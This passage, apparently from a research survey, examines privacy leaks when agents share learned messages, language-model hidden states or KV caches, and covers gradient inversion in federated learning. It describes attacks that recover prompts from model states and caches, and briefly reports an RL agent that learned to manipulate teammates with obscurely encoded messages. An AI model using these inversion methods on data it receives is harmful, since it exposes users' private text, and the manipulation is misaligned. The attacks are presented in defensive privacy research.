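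An attacker could still learn about a scene even if the features were perfectly protected. *Privacy-Preserving Representations are not Enough* (Chelani, Sattler and colleagues, 2023) recovers the contents of a scene from the camera positions that a localisation service sends back. This attack works even if everything sent to the server is private. Some services store no map and instead train a network to find positions directly. *Seeing Through the Weights* (Nasypanyi, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recovers the geometry of a scene from such a network's weights and then generates images of it.

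### Messages computed from a world model

Agents that learn by reinforcement often send much less than a feature map. Takayama, Yoshida and Taniguchi (2026), in *Dreamer-CPC*, gave each agent its own world model and had it compute a short message from the model's hidden state. At each time step, an agent does the following:

1. It updates a running state h from its previous state and action, and from a prediction of what the agents' messages will be.
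2. It combines h with its new observation x to infer a second part of the state, z.
3. It draws a message m at random from probabilities that depend on h, z and earlier messages, and sends it.
4. During training, it tries to reconstruct x from h, z and all the agents' messages.

Because of the last step, every agent trains a decoder for its own observations as part of normal learning. An attacker who obtained an agent's full state, its decoder and the messages would not need to train anything to reconstruct the agent's observations. The two-agent system of Nomura and colleagues, in which the agents steered a point along a star-shaped curve, also contains such a decoder, but that decoder needs only the state.

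But instead of their full state, the agents send two numbers in Nomura and colleagues' system and one to four symbols in *Dreamer-CPC*. Neither system trains a decoder that works from the message alone, and each agent keeps its own parameters. A recipient would have to build a decoder from matched pairs of messages and observations, and the message might not contain enough information to rebuild the observation. Inversion results for full hidden states therefore do not carry over to these messages.

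A world model can also work without a built-in decoder. In *MA-JEPA* (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026), agents learn by predicting the representations of future observations rather than the observations themselves. This leaves no ready-made tool for reconstructing observations, but the representations may still contain the information needed to do so, as Maes and colleagues showed by training a decoder afterwards for a model of the same family. *MA-JEPA* also limits exposure by combining the agents' states only during training. Once trained, each agent acts only on its own history.

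Small messages can still be informative. Nomura and colleagues compared the distances between an agent's messages at every pair of time steps with the distances between the point's true positions at the same steps. The messages reflected the true path better than those in a centralised version, where a single network computed the message from both agents' states. Someone who overheard the messages and knew a few of the true positions could probably work out the rest.

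The two agents also sent nearly identical messages, although they observed different things. Training had rewarded this agreement. An eavesdropper on one agent might therefore learn something about what the other had seen, even if the other never transmitted.

### How much a short message can disclose

For a message made of a few symbols, one can simply count the bits. In a task called Observer, Takayama and colleagues hide a reward in one of the 16 cells of a grid. Agent 1 sees which cell it is but cannot move. Agent 2 can move and dig, but sees only its own position. Agent 1's private observation is one of 16 equally likely locations (if the reward is placed at random), so its entropy is

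log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

In one version, Agent 1's message is a single symbol from an alphabet of 20, which can carry up to

log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits.

The message can encode the entire observation. Agent 1 could assign a different symbol to each location and have four left over, and anyone who knew the code would learn the location from one message.

This is only an upper limit, because the agents invent their own code and might use the same symbol for several locations. The messages did carry some information about where the reward was, since Agent 2 scored higher with them and had no other way to learn the location before digging. It scored about 0.5 without communication, 19.7 with the 20-symbol message, 39.9 with four symbols from an alphabet of five, and 53.6 when the agents shared their observations directly. Takayama and colleagues did not analyse what the messages contained.

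The mutual information between symbols and locations would be easy to measure. One could record a few thousand messages with the true locations, tabulate how often each symbol goes with each location, and calculate the mutual information from the table. Agent 2 could compile such a table itself, since it learns the true location whenever it digs up the reward.

In Observer, Agent 2 needs the location to do its job, so no message can be fully useful and also keep the location private. In the second task, CatchApple, a useful message can keep more private. Agent 1 watches an object fall through a grid of eight columns and eight rows, and Agent 2 must be in the right column when it lands. One row is hidden, so Agent 1 sees either one of 64 positions or a signal that the object is out of sight.

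| | Observer | CatchApple |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's observation | 4 bits | at most 6.02 bits |
| What Agent 2 needs to know | 4 bits | at most 3 bits |
| Capacity of one symbol from 20 | 4.32 bits | 4.32 bits |
| Capacity of four symbols from 5 | 9.29 bits | 9.29 bits |

In CatchApple, Agent 1 could tell Agent 2 the landing column using a message with only eight possible values. Both message formats can carry more information than that, and the training doesn't penalise an agent for using the extra capacity. The 20-symbol format has too few symbols to give every possible observation its own, but this protects Agent 1 only if it sends a single message.

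### How messages add up over time

The information in a series of messages M₁, …, M_T about a private fact X is

I(X; M₁, …, M_T) = Σₜ I(X; Mₜ | M₁, …, Mₜ₋₁).

Each term is the information about X that one message adds for someone who has kept all the earlier ones. The total can never exceed H(X), but it can reach that limit even if each message adds only a little.

In CatchApple, the object starts in one of eight columns and falls straight down or diagonally to either side. That gives 24 possible paths, so the whole sequence of positions contains at most 4.58 bits of information. Agent 1 sends one of 20 symbols at every time step. One message is slightly too small to distinguish all 24 paths, but two are more than enough.

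Randomness in the messages offers little protection if the fact stays the same from one message to the next. Suppose Agent 1 names the right location half the time and otherwise picks one of the other 15 at random. A listener who hears one message is right 50 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, a listener who chooses the location named most often is right about 80 per cent of the time after five messages and about 95 per cent after ten.

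A message computed from a world model can also carry information about something the sender no longer sees. In CatchApple, agents that computed messages from a world model scored 28.5, compared with 5.5 for agents whose messages depended only on the current observation. Agents with a world model but no messages scored 5.9, so the world model alone did not produce the gain. The senders' memory may not explain it either, because the receivers also had world models and could remember earlier messages. If it does, a robot that stops sending messages while a person is in view could still reveal that person's presence later.

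### A usefulness test that also measures leakage

In *Latent Telepathy*, a scout robot sends a navigator 64 numbers that describe the scout's image. If each number takes up 32 bits, the message can hold 2,048 bits, though the navigator needs only one bit to choose the clear corridor.

Wang, Zheng and Wu used linear classifiers, known as linear probes, to check that the representations were useful. A probe multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds up the results and uses the sum to predict, for example, whether a hazard is in view.

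A designer can test whether a message is useful by probing it for a particular fact. An attacker would run the same test to infer a private attribute. A successful probe therefore shows that the message is useful, but also measures a leak to everyone who receives it.

The probe for a visible hazard was right 93.5 per cent of the time. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 85.7 per cent of the time, so the probe removed a little over half the errors. Another probe explained 98.5 per cent of the variation in the number of walls in view. The navigator does not need that number to choose between two corridors, so the robot's message contained more than the task required. The extra information is harmless here, but the result suggests that a probe for the number of people in a room could work as well.

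The hazard probe also understates what a recipient can learn from a well-placed sender. It was tested on images from random positions, but the scout watches the corridors from a fixed post with a good view, and in that setup the navigator almost never chose wrongly. A camera that always watches the same doorway may also reveal more than an average over varied scenes would suggest.

Wang, Zheng and Wu then tried the encoder on a physical robot, after retraining it in simulation to suit the real camera. A probe fitted to simulated images at first did no better than chance. After they refitted its 65 parameters using 53 real images, it correctly detected whether the hazard was present in all 102 cases in live tests. The task was easy, because the hazard was a red slab that a simple count of red pixels could also detect. Still, an attacker with the encoder and a few dozen labelled images could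 learn to read from the robot's messages one fact that the encoder's training had never singled out.

The experiments did not include people, and the researchers, who were studying communication, did not try to reconstruct the scout's images. It is therefore unknown whether anyone could recover a face or the name on a letter from the 64 numbers.

### The missing attacks on learned messages

Such gaps are typical of multi-agent reinforcement learning. Researchers have published many attacks on image encoders and several on the features that cars and localisation services share, but they seem to have published hardly any attempts to recover an agent's private observations from messages that agents have learned to send.

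*The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is probably the closest study to this question, though it had a different purpose. Its agents moved around a grid, each seeing only its own surroundings, and exchanged learned messages. To understand the messages, the researchers trained an "interpreter" to recover the senders' local observations from them, which is in effect an inversion attack.

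The interpreter was significantly more accurate on messages from cooperative agents than on those from a self-interested agent, which had learned to manipulate the others. According to the paper, this suggests that the self-interested agent encoded its observations differently. Its messages may have contained just as much information about what it saw, but encoded in a way the interpreter had not learned to decode.

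## What language-model agents reveal when they share internal states

Attacks on language models give much clearer results than attacks on learned messages between robots. A text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so an attacker can reconstruct it exactly, whereas a reconstructed photograph is at best a good likeness.

### Why agents exchange more than text

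Exchanging text is slow because the sender produces its message one token at a time and the recipient then has to process the whole message again. When Asif and colleagues ran four agents in a chain, the agents worked 4.1 times as fast exchanging KV caches as exchanging text.

Text also leaves things out. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, argue that language is a vague and incomplete record of what a model has computed, and that this causes many failures between cooperating agents. Their system, ThoughtComm, does the following between rounds of a debate:

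1. It takes each agent's hidden state at the last token of its latest answer and joins these vectors into one.
2. An encoder turns the joined vector into a set of factors, which the paper calls thoughts.
3. The system works out which factors affect which agents, and selects the relevant ones for each agent.
4. A small network turns the selected factors into vectors and places them in front of the agent's next input.

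Using ThoughtComm, three agents built on a small Qwen model solved 93 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.8 per cent for agents fine-tuned to debate in text. The gains were smaller for some other models, and in one case ThoughtComm did slightly worse.

ThoughtComm calls a thought "private" if it affects only one agent of a pair, but these thoughts are not secret. The encoder receives every agent's state, and the paper proves that it can separate the private thoughts from the shared ones under certain conditions. Training also produces a decoder that rebuilds the agents' states from the thoughts, which would help whoever runs the system mount an attack.

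Other systems share KV caches. According to Asif and colleagues, LatentMAS passes caches containing an agent's reasoning to the next agent, and Cache-to-Cache converts one model's cache into a form another model can use.

### What a KV cache contains

A transformer processes text in a series of layers. At each attention layer, every token has three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, and uses the results to weight the values it mixes into that token's state. The model stores the keys and values in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The cache has a separate entry for each token at each layer, so it grows with the text.

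In the first layer, an entry depends only on the token and its position. Someone with the weights could compute the entry for every token in the model's vocabulary and look up the one that matches. Entries in deeper layers also depend on the earlier tokens, so a simple lookup no longer works.

Zhifan Luo and colleagues attacked caches directly in *Shadow in the Cache*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. According to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Luo's team showed that a company running a model can recover a user's prompt from the cache, even from the entries of a single layer. Asif and colleagues list three kinds of attack from Luo's paper: inverting the cache, matching it against candidate inputs, and using an instruction to extract what it contains. The last kind should worry designers of multi-agent systems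 most, because a teammate that receives a cache has already loaded it into a language model and may only need to instruct the model to reveal the contents.

A cache can also reveal far more than the text message it replaces. Suppose one agent has read a patient's medical letter and another needs to know when the patient is free. The first agent might send the text "Tuesday after three". Its full cache would cover everything it had read, including the letter. Sending only the cache entries for the last few tokens would reveal less, but those entries also depend on the letter.

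### Why different prompts give different states

In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same internal state in a language model, even though many of the model's individual operations can map different inputs to the same output. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots, in which the state at each position depends only on the token there and the ones before it.

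Let r(s; θ) be the final hidden state at the last token of prompt s, in a model with parameters θ. If the parameters start at random values and training takes any finite number of ordinary gradient steps, then with probability one

s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. A function with this property is called injective. The proof has three main steps.

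1. Take two different prompts and let h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖². The prompts collide, meaning that they give the same state, exactly where h is zero. The model consists of very smooth operations, so h must either be zero everywhere or be zero only on a set of parameters with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
2. The function h is not zero everywhere. One can choose parameters that make the last position attend to the first token where the prompts differ, which gives the two prompts different states. Random starting values therefore have zero probability of causing a collision.
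3. A training step can stretch and bend a region of parameters, but it cannot squash a region with volume into a set without any. Training therefore has zero probability of creating a collision.

The number of possible prompts is finite, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in real models and found no collisions at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last. These distances don't support the idea that deep layers make prompts harder to tell apart, though they don't prove that deep layers are easier to invert, because the states themselves may also get larger with depth.

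The theorem treats the numbers in a state as exact, but computers round them. A state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Choosing a token from a list of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so specifying a prompt of 4,000 tokens takes about 68,000. There are therefore more possible prompts of that length than possible states for the last token, and some prompts must collide. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, so the collision tests are better evidence than the theorem for the prompts people actually write.

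### Recovering a prompt token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into a recovery procedure called SIPIT, which requires the model's weights and the hidden states at every position in one layer. In their example, the model has only three tokens, a, b and c, the user's prompt is "a b", and the attacker holds two states, h₁ and h₂.

1. The attacker runs the model on a, on b and on c, and compares the results with h₁. Only a matches, so the first token is a.
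2. The attacker runs the model on "a a", "a b" and "a c", and compares the states at the second position with h₂. Only "a b" matches, so the second token is b.

The procedure takes at most six trials, three for each position. Trying every two-token prompt would take up to nine, and the difference grows very quickly with prompt length. For a 20-token prompt from Llama's list of 128,255 tokens, the procedure needs at most about 2.6 million trials, while trying every prompt would take up to about 10¹⁰².

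SIPIT usually doesn't need to try the whole list because it uses the model's gradients to choose promising tokens first. On GPT-2 Small, an early, small language model, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour.

A tenth of these prompts were random sequences of tokens, so SIPIT doesn't depend on knowing what people tend to write. It confirms each token by running the model and checking that the state matches. Attacks that reconstruct images with a generative model do rely on what images usually look like, so they may add sharp details that weren't in the original.

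The procedure works only under certain conditions:

- The attacker must have the weights to run candidate tokens through the model. A teammate that uses the same model has them, and anyone can download those of an open-weight model.
- The attacker must have the state at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues mention a leaked KV cache as one natural setting for the attack.
- The model must not have collisions built into it. If a designer gave two tokens exactly the same embedding, nobody could tell them apart.
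- The states must not be rounded too coarsely. SIPIT still works if the error in each state is less than half the smallest distance between the states of two candidate tokens.

The theorem doesn't cover quantised models, whose weights are rounded to save memory, but Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in those either. SIPIT also recovered every test prompt from two models with four-bit weights. In these tests, only the weights were rounded. Rounding the messages coarsely enough would make some tokens indistinguishable.

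Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that anyone who stores or transmits hidden states is in effect handling the user's text and should have the same data-protection duties. This is convincing when the recipient has both the model's weights and the full set of states, but less clear when the recipient has only one of them.

### When a state identifies a prompt but is hard to invert

According to the theorem, the last token's state alone identifies the whole prompt, but this does not guarantee an efficient way to recover it. SIPIT recovers the tokens in order, each from its own state. An attacker with only the last state would have to test complete prompts, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave a more efficient method to future work.

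However, testing a guess is easy, as in the earlier example of the suspected letter. An attacker with the template of a standard letter in which only the diagnosis varies can insert each of a few thousand diseases and see which one produces a matching state. The last state therefore protects a long, unpredictable text much better than a single fact in a predictable one.

ThoughtComm starts from the state of each agent's last token, so SIPIT doesn't apply to it directly. But a single vector may still be enough to recover the text approximately. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) note in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* that earlier researchers had recovered text from single embeddings by training a model to repeatedly correct its guesses.

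Słowikowski and Majewski studied the easier case, in which the attacker has the weights and all the last-layer states. For each position, their attack searches for an input vector that produces the observed state. It then tests the tokens whose embeddings are closest to that vector and chooses the first that reproduces the state.

They tried this attack on GPT-2 with 10-token prompts from web pages. With their standard settings, it recovered 66.9 per cent of prompts exactly. When they doubled the number of search steps and tested up to 10,000 nearby tokens instead of 2,000, it recovered 97.5 per cent. They attribute the gain mainly to the extra candidates, but the extra steps probably contributed too, since another test reached about 84 per cent with 2,000 steps and the smaller number of candidates.

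SIPIT was faster and more accurate than the new attack. On the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered everything at 0.65 seconds per token, while the new attack took 17.8 or 30.6 seconds, depending on its settings.

With the slower attack, the attacker can tell where the recovery failed without seeing the original text. When a recovered token is correct, running it through the model reproduces the observed state almost perfectly. After the first wrong token, the error jumps and stays high. The wrong tokens were mostly common function words, and the attack recovered content words almost perfectly, so names and diagnoses would tend to stay readable even when the recovered text contains errors.

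### Long prompts and attackers without the weights

Exact recovery is slower on larger models. SIPIT took about nine minutes on average to recover 10 tokens on the four-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B. If the time per token stayed the same, a 4,000-token prompt would take about two and a half days on one graphics processor. That would be too slow to read every message between busy agents, but not to recover a single valuable document.

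Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, accepted some errors to attack longer prompts. Their honest-but-curious attacker could be a server that runs the later layers of a split model, or an outside auditor that checks hidden states for signs of unsafe behaviour. An attacker who has the model's weights first searches for input vectors that would produce the observed states, then finds the tokens nearest to those vectors.

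This search tends to fail on deep layers because the gradients become unstable. Dong and colleagues therefore restricted it to combinations of a set of basis vectors for the model's token embeddings, leaving fewer quantities to adjust. They reconstructed a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with an F1 score of 86.88 out of 100 for matching tokens. The reconstruction's semantic similarity to the original was 95.19. Roughly one token in eight was therefore wrong or missing, but a reader would presumably understand most of the medical content. One prompt is too little evidence to judge how often the attack does this well.

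They also considered attackers who don't know the weights. Many models are modified versions of public ones, so an attacker can try to identify the original and use a similar copy. Otherwise, the attacker can query the model and train a decoder, as with images. This approach reached an F1 score of 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

### LCGuard: a trained filter for shared caches

Asif and colleagues designed LCGuard to let agents share caches without revealing their private inputs. Each agent has a task and a sensitive input, such as a retrieved document or information about a user. The agents communicate only through caches, and an attacker trains a decoder to recover the sensitive inputs from some or all of these caches.

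Before an agent sends its keys and values, LCGuard passes them through a small filter network, which trains in competition with the decoders, much as the cars' hiding network did. Training alternates between the decoders and the filters, updating one while the other stays fixed. The filters minimise L_task − βL_rec, where L_task is the agents' error on their task, L_rec is the decoders' reconstruction error, and β sets the weight on privacy.

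Asif and colleagues count an attack as successful if a language model judges that the reconstruction means the same as the original secret. The table shows the results for a chain of four Qwen3-4B agents on PrivacyLens, a set of privacy scenarios. PrivAct trains agents to avoid disclosing secrets in their text, and ADAPT adds random noise to the caches.

| Method | Attack success | Task score | Helpfulness |
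|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected caches | 0.871 | 0.720 | 0.780 |
| PrivAct | 0.845 | 0.700 | 0.612 |
| ADAPT | 0.332 | 0.420 | 0.285 |
| LCGuard, each agent trained separately | 0.259 | 0.671 | 0.650 |
| LCGuard, all agents trained together | 0.216 | 0.710 | 0.710 |

LCGuard reduced successful attacks by about three quarters and barely changed the task score. Helpfulness fell more, from 0.780 to 0.710. PrivAct's result shows that an agent can learn to keep a secret out of what it writes while the secret can still be recovered from its cache.

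Training the filters together worked better because the decoders could combine messages from several agents. Protection was weaker in more complicated networks. For five Qwen3-8B agents connected by several paths, attack success fell from 0.870 to 0.370. The filter kept most of the speed advantage, and agents ran 3.6 times as fast as they did with text.

These results depend on how strong the attackers were. Asif and colleagues tested the decoders on new data, but they don't describe an attacker who trained a new decoder after the filters were finished. The work on the cars' hiding network has the same limitation.

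Their own tests suggest that a better attacker would recover more. At a lower β than in the main test, attack success was 0.285 with a simple decoder and 0.365 with a four-layer transformer. That transformer was still small compared with the agents, and a teammate could adapt its whole language model to do the decoding. The exact figure is also uncertain, because the main result was 0.216 but a separate test of β gave 0.270 for what appears to be the same setting.

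The design of the filter is another reason for caution. For the keys K, the filter computes

K′ = K + W₂ σ(W₁ LN(K)).

LN rescales the keys, W₁ reduces them to a quarter of their size, σ applies a nonlinear function, and W₂ expands the result to full size. The filter does the same to the values. Asif and colleagues say that this reduction limits how much fine detail gets through. But the formula adds the output of W₂ to the original K, and that output can change K in at most a quarter of the available directions, so K′ is identical to K in the rest.

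An attacker with the filter's weights could identify these directions and read that part of the cache unchanged. The attacker could then try to identify the tokens one at a time, as SIPIT does, by comparing only that part. The paper reports no such attack, so it is unclear how much one would recover. Asif and colleagues acknowledge that LCGuard provides no formal privacy guarantee.

### What remains after the conversation moves on

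Some newer language models replace part of the KV cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size array that the model updates with every token, similar to the running state of a world model. A KV cache has a separate entry for each token, so a system can delete the entries for a private passage, although later entries may still reflect it. Each number in a recurrent state can combine contributions from many tokens, so the passage has no separate entries to delete.

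Fu and colleagues tested what an attacker could learn from a small part of the memory that a model keeps during a conversation. They did not study messages between agents, but an agent that passed this internal state to a teammate would expose the same information.

In their main test, Fu and colleagues gave the model Qwen3.5-2B invented histories of people. Each history included a private condition and a secret word, each with four possible values, and some rules for how the model should respond. The researchers took 8,192 numbers from the model's internal state, or 0.174 per cent of it, and converted each to an eight-bit code. They showed the attacker only how many of the eight bits in each code were ones.

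The attacker trained classifiers on data from 384 people and applied them to 128 others, whose histories used different wording. In two runs, it identified the private condition for 83.6 and 89.1 per cent of the new people, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It identified the secret word for 43.0 and 33.6 per cent. It also learned something about each of three response rules from the same 8,192 numbers.

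Noise reduced the leak but did not remove it. In a similar test on another model, accuracy for the private condition was 69 and 83 per cent in two runs without noise. Noise with a standard deviation of one bit reduced it to 49–55 per cent, and doubling the noise reduced it to 37–42 per cent.

The attacker could also infer facts that may never have appeared in the text. A model trained on a sample of the state estimated the ages of 300 synthetic authors from their comments with an average error of 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the typical age.

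Fu and colleagues tested how long private information lasts by training a classifier at the start of a conversation and applying it again after up to 24 turns about public matters. After all 24 turns, it still identified the private condition for 42.2 per cent of people. As a control, they replaced the private condition in each history but kept the same public conversation. The classifier matched the original condition only 21.1 per cent of the time, so the extra accuracy must have come from the private information. The full conversations were fairly short, at just under 950 tokens, so the test doesn't show what would remain after hours of use.

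The classifier had not been retrained for the later states, so an attacker who trained one on states from the end of similar conversations might do better. The old information also continued to influence the model. When Fu and colleagues replaced one conversation's recurrent state with another's, the model's preference between two possible answers shifted towards the other conversation's rule in all 384 cases.

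These attacks only choose among a few known possibilities or estimate a single quantity, whereas SIPIT recovers the wording of a conversation from the states at every position. But if the secret is someone's medical condition, choosing correctly among four possibilities may be enough to reveal it.

### What text messages reveal

Agents that write to one another also leak secrets, but mainly by stating them. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) studied 485 scenarios in which agents worked together in finance, healthcare, law and business. They recorded the agents' messages, tool use, shared memory, logs and final answers. In 61 to 63 per cent of scenarios, at least one of these exposed a secret to someone who was not supposed to have it.

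The way the agents were connected had little effect on this figure but greatly affected which agents received the secret. In a hierarchy of seven agents, the secret reached an agent outside the original group in about half the scenarios. This could happen without any malicious agent, because an agent that was allowed to have the information could pass it to one that wasn't.

Ogundoyin and Ikram then tested whether someone could work out the secret from text that did not disclose it. They checked 2,954 cases using a single source, 3,195 pairs of sources from the same scenario, and 172,949 pairs of agents that might combine what they had seen. A language model flagged 550 possible reconstructions among these 179,098 cases and pairs, but the researchers checked all 550 by hand and confirmed none. Many of the false alarms involved a wrong value, and in 60 of them one agent had already seen the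 secret in full.

By contrast, Asif and colleagues' decoder recovered 76 to 90 per cent of secrets from unprotected caches. Unlike a text message, a cache contains what the agent read as well as what it chose to write. A text message is also easier to check before it is sent, because a filter can find and remove a name or an account number.

But the two studies tested different adversaries. Ogundoyin and Ikram's was a passive reader who saw only text, while Asif and colleagues' attacker trained a decoder on caches paired with their secrets. A reader trained on messages paired with secrets might find patterns in text that an untrained reader misses. The text study also excluded cases in which agents stated the secret outright, so its result of zero is not a leak rate for text as a whole.

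A fair comparison would give the same agents the same secrets and train equally capable attackers on the agents' text and on their caches. Asif and colleagues ran agents that shared text and agents that shared caches, but compared only their speed.

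## How far the comparison with federated learning holds

Sharing hidden representations resembles federated learning in that the raw observations stay with whoever collected them, and only something computed from them is shared. The comparison is reassuring only if federated learning, which has a reputation for protecting privacy, is in fact private, and if a representation reveals no more than a model update does.

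### One round of federated averaging

Federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a shared model in repeated rounds. Suppose the scout and the navigator want to predict how much battery a trip will use. Their model has one parameter, w, and predicts that a trip of x hundred metres uses wx per cent of the battery. If the trip actually used y per cent, the model's loss is ½(wx − y)². The gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with w, is (wx − y)x.

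1. A server sends both robots the current model, w = 2.
2. The scout has made three trips, with (x, y) equal to (1, 3), (2, 5) and (1, 5). Their gradients are −1, −2 and −3, which average −2. The scout moves w by a tenth of that in the opposite direction and sends back 2.2.
3. The navigator has made one trip, (2, 7), with a gradient of −6. It sends back 2.6.
4. The server averages the replies, weighting each by the robot's number of trips: (3 × 2.2 + 1 × 2.6)/4 = 2.3.
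5. The next round starts from w = 2.3.

The server never receives a distance or a battery reading. Real models can have billions of parameters, and each participant usually takes several training steps before replying. FedSGD is the version in which each participant takes only one.

### Secure aggregation

The server sees both replies in this example, although it needs only their weighted total. Secure aggregation lets it compute the total without seeing the individual updates. In a common version, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts.

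Suppose a third robot joins. The three robots' changes to w, each multiplied by the robot's number of trips, are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The secret numbers are 7 for the scout and the navigator, 4 for the scout and the third robot, and 2 for the navigator and the third robot.

- The scout adds 7, subtracts 4 and sends 3.6.
- The navigator subtracts 7, adds 2 and sends −4.4.
- The third robot adds 4, subtracts 2 and sends 2.3.

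The messages add up to 1.5, the same total as the original changes, because the secret numbers cancel out. Real systems choose the secret numbers so that each message looks random on its own.

Secure aggregation needs more than two participants to be useful. With only two robots, the scout received the new model, 2.3, and knew its own reply, 2.2. If it also knew how many trips each robot had made, it could calculate what the navigator sent: 4 × 2.3 − 3 × 2.2 = 2.6.

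### Where the likeness ends

| | Model update in federated learning | Hidden representation sent to a teammate |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | Usually many records mixed together | One observation, or one agent's recent history |
| Can participants add it to others before anyone reads it? | Yes, because the server needs only the total | Usually not, because the teammate needs the individual message |
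| When does sending stop? | Normally when training ends | Not while the agents are working together |
| Who receives it? | A server, which returns a combined model | One or more other agents |

Averaging several records makes an update harder to interpret. Countless sets of three trips have an average gradient of −2, so the scout's reply reveals little about any one trip. In the scout's camera message, however, all 64 numbers describe the same corridor at the same moment. The number of records in an update also varies, and the navigator's update came from a single trip, so averaging did not obscure it.

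An update also depends on how wrong the model was. If the navigator's trip had been (3, 6), the model would have predicted it perfectly and the gradient would have been zero. The server would have learned that the battery use was twice the distance, but not the distance itself. A representation, however, has to describe an observation even when it is predictable.

Agents that share representations can rarely add their messages together. The navigator needs to know what the scout saw, and it might not be able to work out which corridor is blocked from the sum of several robots' messages. But if a group of cars needed only the average speed on a road, secure aggregation would work as well for them as it does for model updates.

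The timing differs greatly. At ten messages a second, the scout sends 36,000 an hour, whereas federated training normally ends after a set number of rounds. However, anyone who has the finished model can still try to find out what was in the training data.

The recipients in the two settings are more alike than they appear in the table. The server in federated learning has the model each participant used to compute its update, just as a teammate has the encoder. Participants also receive the combined model, so they can attack one another too. The practical difference is that hospitals can choose who runs their server and bind that organisation by contract, while a car broadcasts to whichever cars are nearby.

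A fleet could also use both methods, training its encoder by federated averaging and then broadcasting features on the road. Secure aggregation during training would not protect those features.

### Closer relatives

Most research on federated learning concerns the horizontal form, in which each participant has separate records of the same kind, such as the two robots' trips. In vertical federated learning, the participants hold different features of the same records. Jose and Simeone give as examples sensors in different places and insurance companies that use health records from different hospitals. Two robots that see different parts of one building also fit the vertical form.

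Participants in horizontal federated learning benefit from working together only while they train the model, but in the vertical form they can also benefit when they use it. Jose and Simeone therefore distinguish four arrangements, in which agents share information during training, use, both or neither. In ordinary federated learning, agents share information only during training, while the scout and the navigator depend on sharing during use.

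Jose and Simeone also measure what agents lose by not sharing during use. Let Y be the answer that agent k needs, X_k its own observation, X^(−k) the other agents' observations, and T the training data, which all the agents have shared. Without privacy limits, the loss is

I(Y; X^(−k) | X_k, T).

This quantity is how much more agent k could learn about the answer from the other observations, given everything it already has. It can be large for the navigator no matter how good the training was, because training data doesn't show whether a corridor around the corner is blocked today.

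Split learning is also similar to multi-agent communication, because the data owner keeps sending hidden representations after training if the network stays divided. The attacks on split learning and split inference described earlier are therefore better evidence about the privacy of agents' messages than findings on federated averaging. Agents may even be more exposed, because teammates often all have the same encoder, whereas a server in split learning doesn't need to have the data owner's layers.

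Federated reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error without pooling their experience, can resemble either form. If robots in different buildings each learn to navigate and a server averages their updates, the learning is horizontal, and the battery example applies almost unchanged. If the robots instead work in one building and each needs to know what the others see, they must exchange information while they act, as in the vertical form.

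Even horizontal federated learning may protect agents less well than it protects hospitals. A robot's latest experience may consist of a hundred views of the same room, so an update that mixes them could still reveal a lot about that room. Robots may also keep learning, and so keep sending updates, throughout their working lives.

### Recovering records from an update

Ren and Zhang (2026) state in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* that keeping data on local devices does not by itself ensure privacy, because gradients can contain rich information about the training data. A small change to the battery model shows how gradients can contain this information.

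Suppose the model has a second parameter, b, currently zero, and predicts wx + b. The gradient for b is the prediction error, and the gradient for w is the error multiplied by x. For the navigator's trip, these are −3 and −6. The server divides −6 by −3 and gets x = 2, so the trip was 200 metres long. The model predicted 4 per cent for that distance and was 3 percentage points too low, so the server can work out that the trip used 7 per cent of the battery, and it then has the whole record exactly.

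The same division does not recover any of the scout's three distances. The scout's average gradients are −2 for w and −5/3 for b, so the result is 1.2, a weighted average of the distances.

In a deep network, an attacker usually has to search for the record. Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han described this method, known as gradient inversion, in 2019. The attacker starts with a random image x and label y, calculates the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them to minimise

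d(∇L(x, y), ∇L(x*, y*)).

L is the model's loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to all the model's parameters, and d is a distance. x* and y* are the participant's private image and label. The attacker doesn't know them but has received the gradient the participant computed from them.

Jonas Geiping and colleagues improved the method in 2020. They compared only the directions of the two gradients, and added a penalty R for images that are not smooth. If g(x) is the gradient for the attacker's image and g* is the one it received, the attacker minimises

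1 − ⟨g(x), g*⟩ / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g*‖) + λR(x).

This search is almost the same as searching for an image that matches a hidden representation, except that it matches a gradient instead of the encoder's output. Zhu and colleagues attacked small, simple networks. Geiping and colleagues later recovered larger images from ResNets, a widely used family of image networks.

### Attacks on modern image networks

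In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025, revised 2026), Valadi, Beerens and colleagues tested whether such attacks work on the networks people use now. Their attacker is an honest-but-curious server that sees each participant's update. They made its task easy by mostly using updates from a single image and a single training step, giving it the correct label, and looking for especially vulnerable images.

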